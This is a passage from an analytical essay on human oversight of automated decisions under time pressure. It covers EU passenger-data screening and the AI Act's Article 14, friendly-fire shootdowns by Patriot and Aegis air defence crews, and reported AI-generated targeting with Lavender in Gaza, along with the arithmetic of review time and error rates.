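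On 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) but interpreted it narrowly. The Court relied on European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found the automated match to be wrong for at least five out of six people identified. Because of these errors, it held that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly.

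The figure describes only the small minority of passengers whom the software flagged. A letter from the EDPB, the board of Europe's national data protection authorities, cites Commission statistics for 2019 showing that the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11%. Out of 100,000 passengers, the software flagged 590 and the units dropped 480 of those hits, or 81%, which is slightly below five in six. But a dropped hit is not always a wrong one. For example, the European Commission (2020) notes in its review of the Directive that some units do not forward hits for offences the Directive does not cover.

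An error rate this high is tolerable only because reviewers can check the hits before anyone acts on them. Suppose 500 of 600 hits are wrong. If the police stopped everyone the software flagged, they would stop 500 people by mistake. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the bad hits when they have enough time and 40% when they are rushed (both rates are invented). With the same software, the police would then wrongly stop 25 people after an unhurried review and 200 after a rushed one. If action follows a hit too quickly for any review, all 500 errors remain, and if the action is also irreversible, nobody can correct them afterwards.

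PNR reviewers find mistakes by the software all the time, whereas an officer at a passport gate hardly ever sees one. This experience should protect reviewers against automation bias, though it could also teach them to dismiss hits too quickly. They also face pressure to accept hits. The EDPS observes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, and those consequences would be serious for an official who cleared a future terrorist.

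The Court set conditions that address part of this problem. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit justifies suspicion, and the units must document their reviews. The units must not pass on a hit if the review produces no reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. When the police decide what to do, they must give the human assessment preference over the automated one. According to the European Commission, every member state had already written the duty of manual review into its law by 2020. That legal duty does not show how well reviewers carry it out, and the five-in-six figure covers only the hits they rejected, not the wrong hits they confirmed or the dangerous passengers whom the software never flagged.

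The digital rights network EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that an error rate of five in six is itself ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable. The Court answered that the errors limit the system's suitability without removing it, since the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. That is reasonable up to a point, because one correct hit in six may be worth having if checking takes little effort. But the review is intrusive, as the Court mentioned, because officials closely examine the data of each wrongly flagged person. Dropping the hit spares that person a police interview but does not undo the intrusion.

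### Why the Court restricted machine learning

The Directive requires the screening criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It added that opaque software could make human review pointless. If a reviewer cannot find out why the program flagged a passenger, there are no reasons for the reviewer to check or for the passenger to challenge in court.

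Kuşkonmaz calls this a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms. The Court's wording is narrower, because engineers could still train a model once, freeze it, and have officials approve each new version. But the Court's concern about opacity also applies to a frozen model, so she is probably right about the practical effect unless the model's results come with reasons that a reviewer can test.

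The Court also required the units to revise their criteria regularly, based on experience, to reduce the number of wrong hits. The criteria are limits set in advance, and later review should improve them. But the European Commission found that police in some countries told the units little about what happened to the hits passed to them, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. Without that feedback, a unit knows which hits its own staff rejected but not which of the others led to a criminal.

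### When an appeal comes too late

An appeal is a later review that the affected person starts. This gives it an advantage over an audit, because a refused traveller knows about the decision and has a strong reason to contest it. However, appeals correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against an authorisation they should not have received.

Applicants refused under ETIAS have a right to appeal in the country that refused them, under that country's law. A Canadian refused by Portugal would have to use a Portuguese procedure from Canada. The Regulation also allows her to apply again, which she may prefer. Either way, she needs to know why she was refused. On PNR, the Court held that the authorities need not reveal the screening criteria during the administrative procedure, but must enable the person to understand how those criteria work and decide whether to go to court. The judge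 must then be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the person concerned, except where state security is at stake.

How much an appeal can repair depends on when it succeeds. Suppose the Canadian applies ten days before her sister's wedding in Lisbon and the software confuses her with a wanted person. To attend, she needs the mistake corrected before the last flight that would get her there in time. If the central unit notices it within its 12 hours, she loses nothing. If the national unit asks for documents, its answer may take 18 days, and she would miss the wedding. Winning an appeal a few months later would get her an authorisation valid for up to three years, but too late for the wedding.

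A wrong PNR hit can cause harm faster, because police may question or detain the passenger on landing if a reviewer confirms it. Under the Directive, the person can later have the data corrected and claim compensation for any damage, but compensation does not undo a night in a cell or a missed connection.

Removal at the border is even harder to repair. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external borders, gives people who are refused entry a right to appeal, but the appeal does not suspend the refusal. An airline may fly the traveller home before a judge considers the case. Removal ruins a tourist's holiday, but it can do irreversible harm to someone who faces torture at home. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), which concerned an Eritrean asylum seeker held at a Paris airport, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a person with a serious claim of such a risk must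 have access to a remedy that automatically suspends removal.

If an appeal automatically suspends removal until the judge decides, it counts as real-time oversight in Baum and Laux's sense, even if it takes months. Without suspension, the judge can only declare afterwards that the removal was wrong.

### Article 14 and its exception for borders

The EU's AI Act lists AI that assesses the risk posed by people who intend to enter the EU among its high-risk uses. ETIAS would fall under this heading if its screening software counts as AI, which is not certain, because the Act does not aim to cover software that merely executes rules written by people. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

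- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Baum and Laux distinguish these requirements from the EU's general data protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawyers widely read that rule as requiring a person in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system.

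Article 14 sets no minimum time for oversight. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so one can argue that an overseer needs enough time to use the listed powers. But the power to "reverse" an output is of little use once an airline has flown the traveller home.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means finding out who somebody is by comparing, for example, a face in a camera image with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Passport gates are outside this rule because they only check whether travellers are who they claim to be. The two-person check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, but the rest of Article 14 still applies.

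The Act's preamble justifies the exception by the special features of these fields and says that the check should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays. The case for it is clear at a small border post at night, where only one trained officer may be on duty. If a camera picks out a suspected kidnapper walking towards the exit, the officer may lose him while waiting for a colleague to check the match.

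The objection is that the exception covers the fields in which a wrong match can lead to arrest, detention or removal, and in which the people affected may have little chance to contest it. It is also broader than the argument for it. The kidnapper example justifies stopping a man first and checking the match immediately afterwards, but not skipping the second check on someone who is already sitting in an interview room. A better exception would apply only while there is too little time for a second person to check the match, and would require that check before any further step.

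The safety lost under the exception depends on how independent the two checks are. In the experiment on false matches described in the previous section, volunteers accepted 21% of the software's errors at its strictest setting. If two people erred independently at that rate, both would accept only about 4% of those errors (0.21 × 0.21). But they would be looking at the same two similar faces and would often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be between 4% and 21%.

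None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, including border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. ETIAS may have longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave AI components of the EU's large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027, which would include ETIAS if it launches in spring 2027.

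The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European air defence crew therefore has no rights or duties under Article 14, however little time it has to decide, and depends on the law of armed conflict and its own country's military rules.

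## Air defence systems that fired on the wrong aircraft

In May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi fighter over the Persian Gulf for about an hour. The captain decided not to fire, and two missiles from the fighter killed 37 of his crew. In July 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire at what his crew had identified as an Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, connect the two events because the United States gave its captains in the region more freedom to fire first after the attack on the Stark.

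An air defence crew has no safe default, unlike a passport gate, which can stay shut with little harm. The point of no return also depends on what is approaching. For a friendly or civilian aircraft, it is the moment the crew fires, and for an enemy missile, it is the last moment when firing could still stop the attack. The crew has to act before it knows for certain which one it is facing.

### How an engagement runs

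Most air defence systems go through the same four steps:

1. **Detect.** A radar picks up an object and calculates its speed and path. Operators call the result a track.
2. **Classify.** Software compares the track with stored profiles and labels it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Equipment known as IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.
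3. **Prioritise.** If there are several threats, software ranks them.
4. **Engage.** A launcher fires an interceptor at the target.

The target's speed largely determines how long the crew has:

decision window = (distance when the crew first sees the track − distance at the last useful launch) ÷ closing speed

Suppose a crew first sees a track 60 km away and must launch before it comes within 15 km (both figures are invented). They have 180 seconds if the track is an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second, and 30 seconds if it is a ballistic missile approaching at 1,500 metres per second.

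In manual operation, the system fires only if the operator approves. In automatic operation, it fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless the operator vetoes it in time. Bode and Watts argue that the two can become the same in practice, because an operator who must approve at machine speed has little more than a brief chance to object. But if the operator freezes, only a system in automatic operation fires.

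### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot system to shoot down ballistic missiles. Patriot crews were not generally responsible for fighting aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters such as their own.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the shooting down of a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched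 an interceptor, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew had followed its rules. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence, and the authorities charged and disciplined nobody. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and most of them arose before the crew's minute began:

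- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
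- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.
- The return procedures for coalition aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The inquiry also judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them. To wait, they would have had to risk their lives on the software being wrong, and their training gave them little reason to suspect that it was.

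Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the plane's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the plane for a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Each site's report made the others more confident that the plane was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not explain how. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

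Humans were more involved in this engagement than in the first, and people at three locations agreed on the target. Their agreement was poor evidence because their judgements were not independent. Both batteries observed the same aircraft with the same type of radar and software, and the command centre started from the first battery's report. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches has the same weakness.

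### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot systems wrongly destroyed two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. Bode and Watts count 11 Patriot engagements in total, so these two mistakes made up 18% of them. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of engagements.

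The same arithmetic explains why a missing IFF reply was weak evidence. If IFF failed on one sortie in 1,000, an invented figure, there would be 41 friendly flights that gave no reply, compared with nine missiles. A crew that treated a missing reply as proof of an enemy would be wrong more often than right. The actual failure rate may well have been higher, since the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Reviews of many training exercises had identified the weakness before anyone died, and the Board was puzzled that the military had not properly fixed it.

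The two reviews recommended different remedies. The most concrete of the RAF recommendations that the Ministry of Defence published concern the aircraft, including an IFF check by radio after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would prevent the false alarm from reaching a Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board also wanted the IFF fixed, along with safe return corridors for aircraft and better data links between air defence systems. But it also called for operators to have more control over a system that it described as largely automatic. It reasoned that the automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

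### Two airliners: Iran Air 655 and PS752

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that can track many targets at once. The crew had to judge an aircraft's type because Aegis does not determine it. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew misidentified the airliner.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and flew towards the Vincennes while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up an IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had left the IFF equipment set to the distance of the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Rogers,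 the ship's commander, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat.

The airliner was climbing, and the ship's sensors recorded this correctly. But when it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

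The radar data were largely right but people misread them, so the shooting counts against the view that more human judgement always makes a weapon safer. Bode and Watts partly blame the display. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anybody who looked up the old number would have found a descending plane. The officials who reviewed the investigation could not establish why the crew made the error.

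The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data that day. Bode and Watts report that its captain rightly judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and so chose not to fire. The Vincennes was in a gun battle at the time, which may have made its crew more likely to think the aircraft was attacking.

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior officer in the US armed forces, doubted that the altitude reports decided the outcome. He argued that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from nine miles away, and that Rogers was right to suspect it until someone proved otherwise. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude would not have saved the airliner. But that standard is very hard on civilians, because a crew that misses a radio call has no other obvious way to show within five minutes that its plane is an airliner. Crowe was also not neutral. According to the Los Angeles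 Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the investigation contradicted him on both points.

Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, such as a descending altitude, especially when the captain is about to fire. He also wanted designers to consider making the main display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Either measure could fit within 20 seconds, because reading an altitude takes far less time than working out a pilot's intentions. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

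Crews can still fail to correct one another. In December 2024, after a Houthi drone and missile attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official summary that lists "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. The Navy uses that phrase to mean that crew members did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

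On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew with even less time to decide fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Bode and Watts estimate that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy radio traffic. If so, the chain of command required approval, but the operator fired without it.

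The ten-second figure comes from press accounts and Iranian statements, so it is less reliable than the RAF inquiry's one minute or the Pentagon's five. All three crews made the same kind of mistake despite having very different amounts of time, which suggests that more time is not enough by itself. The correct altitude was available, but Rogers did not get it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, but could have learned little in that time without better communications.

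### A study of 28 air defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated, recording which tasks designers had automated and how upgrades had changed the operator's role. They then examined four systems involved in shootings: Aegis, Patriot, the Tor-M1 that destroyed PS752, and the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

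They conclude that the operator's role is now both minimal and "impossibly complex". The operator does little while the software works, but must recognise when it has made a mistake, which requires knowing how the software classifies targets and what else is in the sky. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US Army grew so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it reduced the training and experience of the crews it relied on to catch the software's errors.

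The catalogue also includes reaction times. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, and the Russian S-400 needs nine or ten. A crew can't deliberate much in six seconds, but it may have longer if the target is still far away, because these figures describe only how quickly the system can fire.

Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim in the study is that governments, by using such systems for decades, have come to accept a reduced human role as appropriate without ever saying so. They worry that this unstated norm will weaken any future treaty on autonomous weapons. They want a treaty to require that operators understand the system and the situation, and can question the machine's choice of target.

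The evidence that people's role has shrunk is stronger than the evidence for a norm. Governments may have automated air defence because missiles became faster, regardless of what they thought was appropriate. An unstated norm is also hard to test, but one test is whether governments ever return control to people after a disaster. The United States did so in 2003, when it began to require specific Air Force authorisation before a Patriot crew could engage. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments that did not change the underlying trend, and the later history of the systems they catalogued provides some support for this view.

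The study has two other limits. First, the catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and the rules under which crews fight are mostly secret. Bode and Watts call the entries indicative. Second, they selected the shootings because something had gone wrong. Failures can show how operators make mistakes, but not how often operators with the same limited role decide correctly. Measuring that would require counting the successful interceptions and the many times a crew looked at a friendly aircraft and held its fire. In 2003, Patriot crews and their software fired on almost none of the 41,000 sorties.

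### The case for supervised automatic engagement

Defenders of automation argue that a human decision can come too late for any defence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army and criticised how the Army used it, accepts this for ballistic missiles. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, he says the process is too complex and leaves too little time for a person to take part directly. He also wrote that the 2003 authorisation rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because crews could not get permission before a ballistic missile arrived.

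The nine successful engagements in 2003 support the defenders, although official success rates can be unreliable. After the 1991 war, the Army claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the figure below 9%. The 2003 results are more credible because the Defense Science Board accepted eight of the nine as successes only after checking them against other sensors. However, the board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow.

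Suppose a short pause before every launch in 2003 would have saved one of the two friendly aircraft. If a missile that got through did as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, the pause would have been worthwhile only if it let through fewer than one of the nine missiles on average. If each missile did ten times as much harm, the limit would have been about one missile in 90. The case for waiting would be much stronger with an airliner in the sky. No single delay is right for every battery, which is a problem for proposals such as a fixed five-second pause.

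A rule that lets the system fire automatically at missiles but requires approval for aircraft fails when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as it did with both planes in 2003. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles would help, as the RAF inquiry recognised, but Bode and Watts note that if the criteria are too narrow, the system misses real missiles that fly a little slower or at a different angle than expected.

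Commanders can at least adjust the arrangement to the threat. Supervised automatic fire is easy to justify during a heavy missile attack when friendly aircraft are on the ground or in known corridors, but much harder to justify when missiles are rare and the sky is crowded, as it was over Iraq. Holding fire is sometimes a safe default. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

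## Approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza

An army that plans to bomb a suspected militant at home is rarely as short of time as an air defence crew that may be under attack. Officers who doubt his identity can wait and check the evidence again the next day, which is fairly safe unless he is about to attack someone. Bombing the house may kill him and his whole family, and no later review can undo that. Yet one Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds approving each target of this kind early in the Gaza war, as Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024).

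Yuval Abraham wrote the investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all worked directly with AI that generated targets. They described Lavender, a program for finding suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

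### From score to strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Before each such strike, an officer had to confirm the man's rank from several sources and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's armed wing, so a list of a few dozen people grew to tens of thousands. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of the investigation in a public archive of AI failures, gives the officers' account of what followed:

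1. Software trained on data about known militants gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she is to be one.
2. The army sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.
3. An officer checks that the person is male, for example by listening to a voice.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when the person enters his family home.
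5. Aircraft bomb the house, usually at night, if the expected number of civilian deaths is within a preset limit.

In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the software starts from a few confirmed militants and scores everyone else on their similarity to those militants. The officers said it sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests frequent changes of phone or address as warning signs. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) objects that people fleeing a war also change phones and addresses often.

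The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when army intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed.

Sampling error adds little doubt to this figure. With 300 names, for example, it would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing, and one source said the training data had included civil defence workers. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower scores resemble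 known militants less, so the error rate on those days was probably higher than in the sample.

### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

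The first of these denials is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, of which +972 obtained a recording. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. He was describing an operation in May 2021, so the lecture is evidence that a scoring system existed but doesn't establish how officers used one two years later.

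The IDF and the officers may be describing different aspects of the checks, since the IDF statement sets out what its directives require and the officers described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them, but that the available evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy. The Guardian's report was not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

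N1's *Dokumentarni film razotkriva tajne sustave kojima se Izrael služi u masovnom ubijanju* reports that a 2026 documentary, *NAZA*, includes anonymous testimony from 24 members of the Israeli military. They describe AI systems built to identify large numbers of low-ranking suspects, and night-time bombing of those suspects' homes. Abraham directed the film with Rachel Szor, so this additional testimony does not come from an independent investigator, and some of the 24 may be the officers he interviewed in 2024.

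Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. This finding supports the officers' complaints about the software, but it does not show how long anyone spent checking a name. Nobody has independently audited the 10% error rate.

The officers also disagree about dates. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that the tracking programs covered everyone on the list a few weeks after that. If E. is right, the 20-second check may have applied to far fewer strikes than the size of the list suggests.

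### Inherent and induced time pressure

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, compare target approval in Gaza with nuclear early warning. They call the scarcity of time in nuclear early warning inherent, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact and no commander can lengthen that by hiring staff or changing an order. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the scarcity was induced, because superiors pressed people to approve targets as fast as the software produced them.

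Some officials hope that AI will ease the inherent kind by detecting a launch sooner, leaving national leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it for three reasons. A high success rate in tests cannot establish whether today's alarm is the rare false one. The software may make mistakes that no person would. It may also be unable to explain its alarm. Leaders would therefore have to verify the alarm before acting on it, which takes time:

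net time gained = time saved in detection − extra time spent on verification

As an invented example, if AI raised the alarm three minutes earlier but its output took five minutes longer to verify, leaders would lose two minutes. Officers have to check a conventional radar alarm too, so only the additional checking counts against the AI, which makes the argument weaker than it first appears.

In Gaza, pressure for more targets came from above. In an opinion article, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had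 attacked 15,000 targets. B. described the same pressure lower down: "Bring us more targets."

Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell one day. If the enemy had been setting the pace, a quiet day would have given officers a chance to check names more carefully, but he used it to add more. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

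Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender as unavoidable. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises her reasons. Hamas held more than 240 hostages, foreign governments were pressing Israel to finish quickly, and Israel faced threats on several other fronts with an army that depended on reservists. American forces in Afghanistan, by contrast, had nearly two decades to study their targets.

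These were real reasons to hurry, but they set a deadline of weeks or months for the whole campaign. An army can meet such a deadline by adding reviewers or attacking fewer people instead of checking each name faster, so the army still chose how long to spend on each man's file.

Officers had little time to check a man's location, because he might leave home again within hours of the tracking software reporting his return. They could have established who he was on any of the days before that alert, yet this was the check they hurried. According to the investigation, officers sometimes bombed a house without verifying in real time that the man was still inside.

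### The staff hours a longer check would take

A reviewer can check 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, or two an hour at 30 minutes each. The table applies these rates to a list of 37,000 names and assumes 50 reviewers who each work ten hours a day. The results are only illustrative, because the list changed size constantly, the IDF denies that it was a kill list, and nobody has established how many of the people on it an officer checked.

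| Time per name | Names per reviewer per hour | Staff hours for 37,000 names | Days for 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | about 206 | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | about 3,080 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 18,500 | 37 |

The army could have done the half-hour check on each target before striking it, without checking the whole list before it bombed anybody. The check takes 90 times as long as a 20-second one, so an army in a hurry might reject it, but it would not have required many people. The army struck an average of about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days, including buildings and other targets that had nothing to do with Lavender. Half an hour on every one of them would have taken 215 staff hours a day, or 22 people working ten-hour shifts. Even at two hours per target, fewer than 90 people could have done it. They would have needed suitable training and access to the intelligence,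 but the number is small for a national military.

B.'s account of his workday supports the same conclusion. He said he did "dozens" of these checks a day. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take five hours, which is a lot of work but possible. The checks alone did not fill his shift, though he may have had other duties.

An officer who defended the practice gave a different reason, that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. By a rough calculation, half-hour checks would have taken five hours of staff time for each person spared if they had caught all 3,700 wrongly listed people, and 20 hours if they had caught only a quarter. These figures don't count the relatives in the house, and two of the officers said the rules at first allowed a strike on a junior suspect to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

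### What a 20-second check can catch

A person can recognise most men's voices in a few seconds. The officers said the army assumed that a woman on the list must be a mistake, since the armed wings have no female members. The check would therefore catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife but miss one that had passed to his son or brother. B. said that cases of the second kind made up most of Lavender's mistakes. If one in five of the 3,700 wrongly listed people were women (an invented share), a perfect check would remove the 740 women and leave 2,960 men.

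Even with more time, an officer who had only the target's voice to go on could not have told a militant from a civil defence worker with similar phone contacts. To prevent such a mistake, an officer would have to read the intelligence behind the score and have the authority to reject the name. According to the officers, the army did not require them to read the intelligence and asked them to treat Lavender's result essentially as an order. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access to such errors and perhaps also the causal power to stop them.

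By Baum and Laux's test, B. held an approval gate, because nobody had permission to bomb until he had made his check. Amoroso and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in calling approval under such conditions "a procedural façade of control". B.'s check could stop the bombing of a wrongly listed woman, but not of a wrongly listed man. Calling B. the human in the loop, or counting how many strikes a person approved, hides this difference.

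The limit on civilian deaths seems to have stopped more strikes than the voice check did. B. said that when the army cut the limit to five, attacks became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit again. Human decisions still shaped who died, but people made many of them in advance, when they chose the threshold and the permitted number of deaths. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* points out that generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly.

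A final check lasting seconds can be enough if an analyst has already examined the evidence that the particular man is a fighter. The colleague doing the final check then only has to confirm that the file and the voice belong to the same person. The IDF says its directives require this examination, but the officers said that nobody had to do it for junior suspects. The intelligence staff had checked a sample of the software's names, which let them estimate how often it was wrong but not identify which of the other names were mistakes.

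B. defended the software. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His concern about the soldier is reasonable, since grieving people may judge badly, and no published figure compares Lavender's errors with those of analysts working by hand. But the ease he describes is also dangerous. An essay in The Conversation cites 1992 research arguing that people who work with computers can come to feel less responsible for the consequences.

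The missing comparison also matters to the legal argument. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an army which knows its list is 10% wrong accepts that it will almost certainly attack people it is not allowed to attack, and so breaks the law of armed conflict. The error rate alone does not establish this, because careful analysts make mistakes too. Their other charge, that Israel failed to take the precautions the law requires before an attack, is stronger. If the officers' account is right, the army could have checked targets for longer and chose not to.

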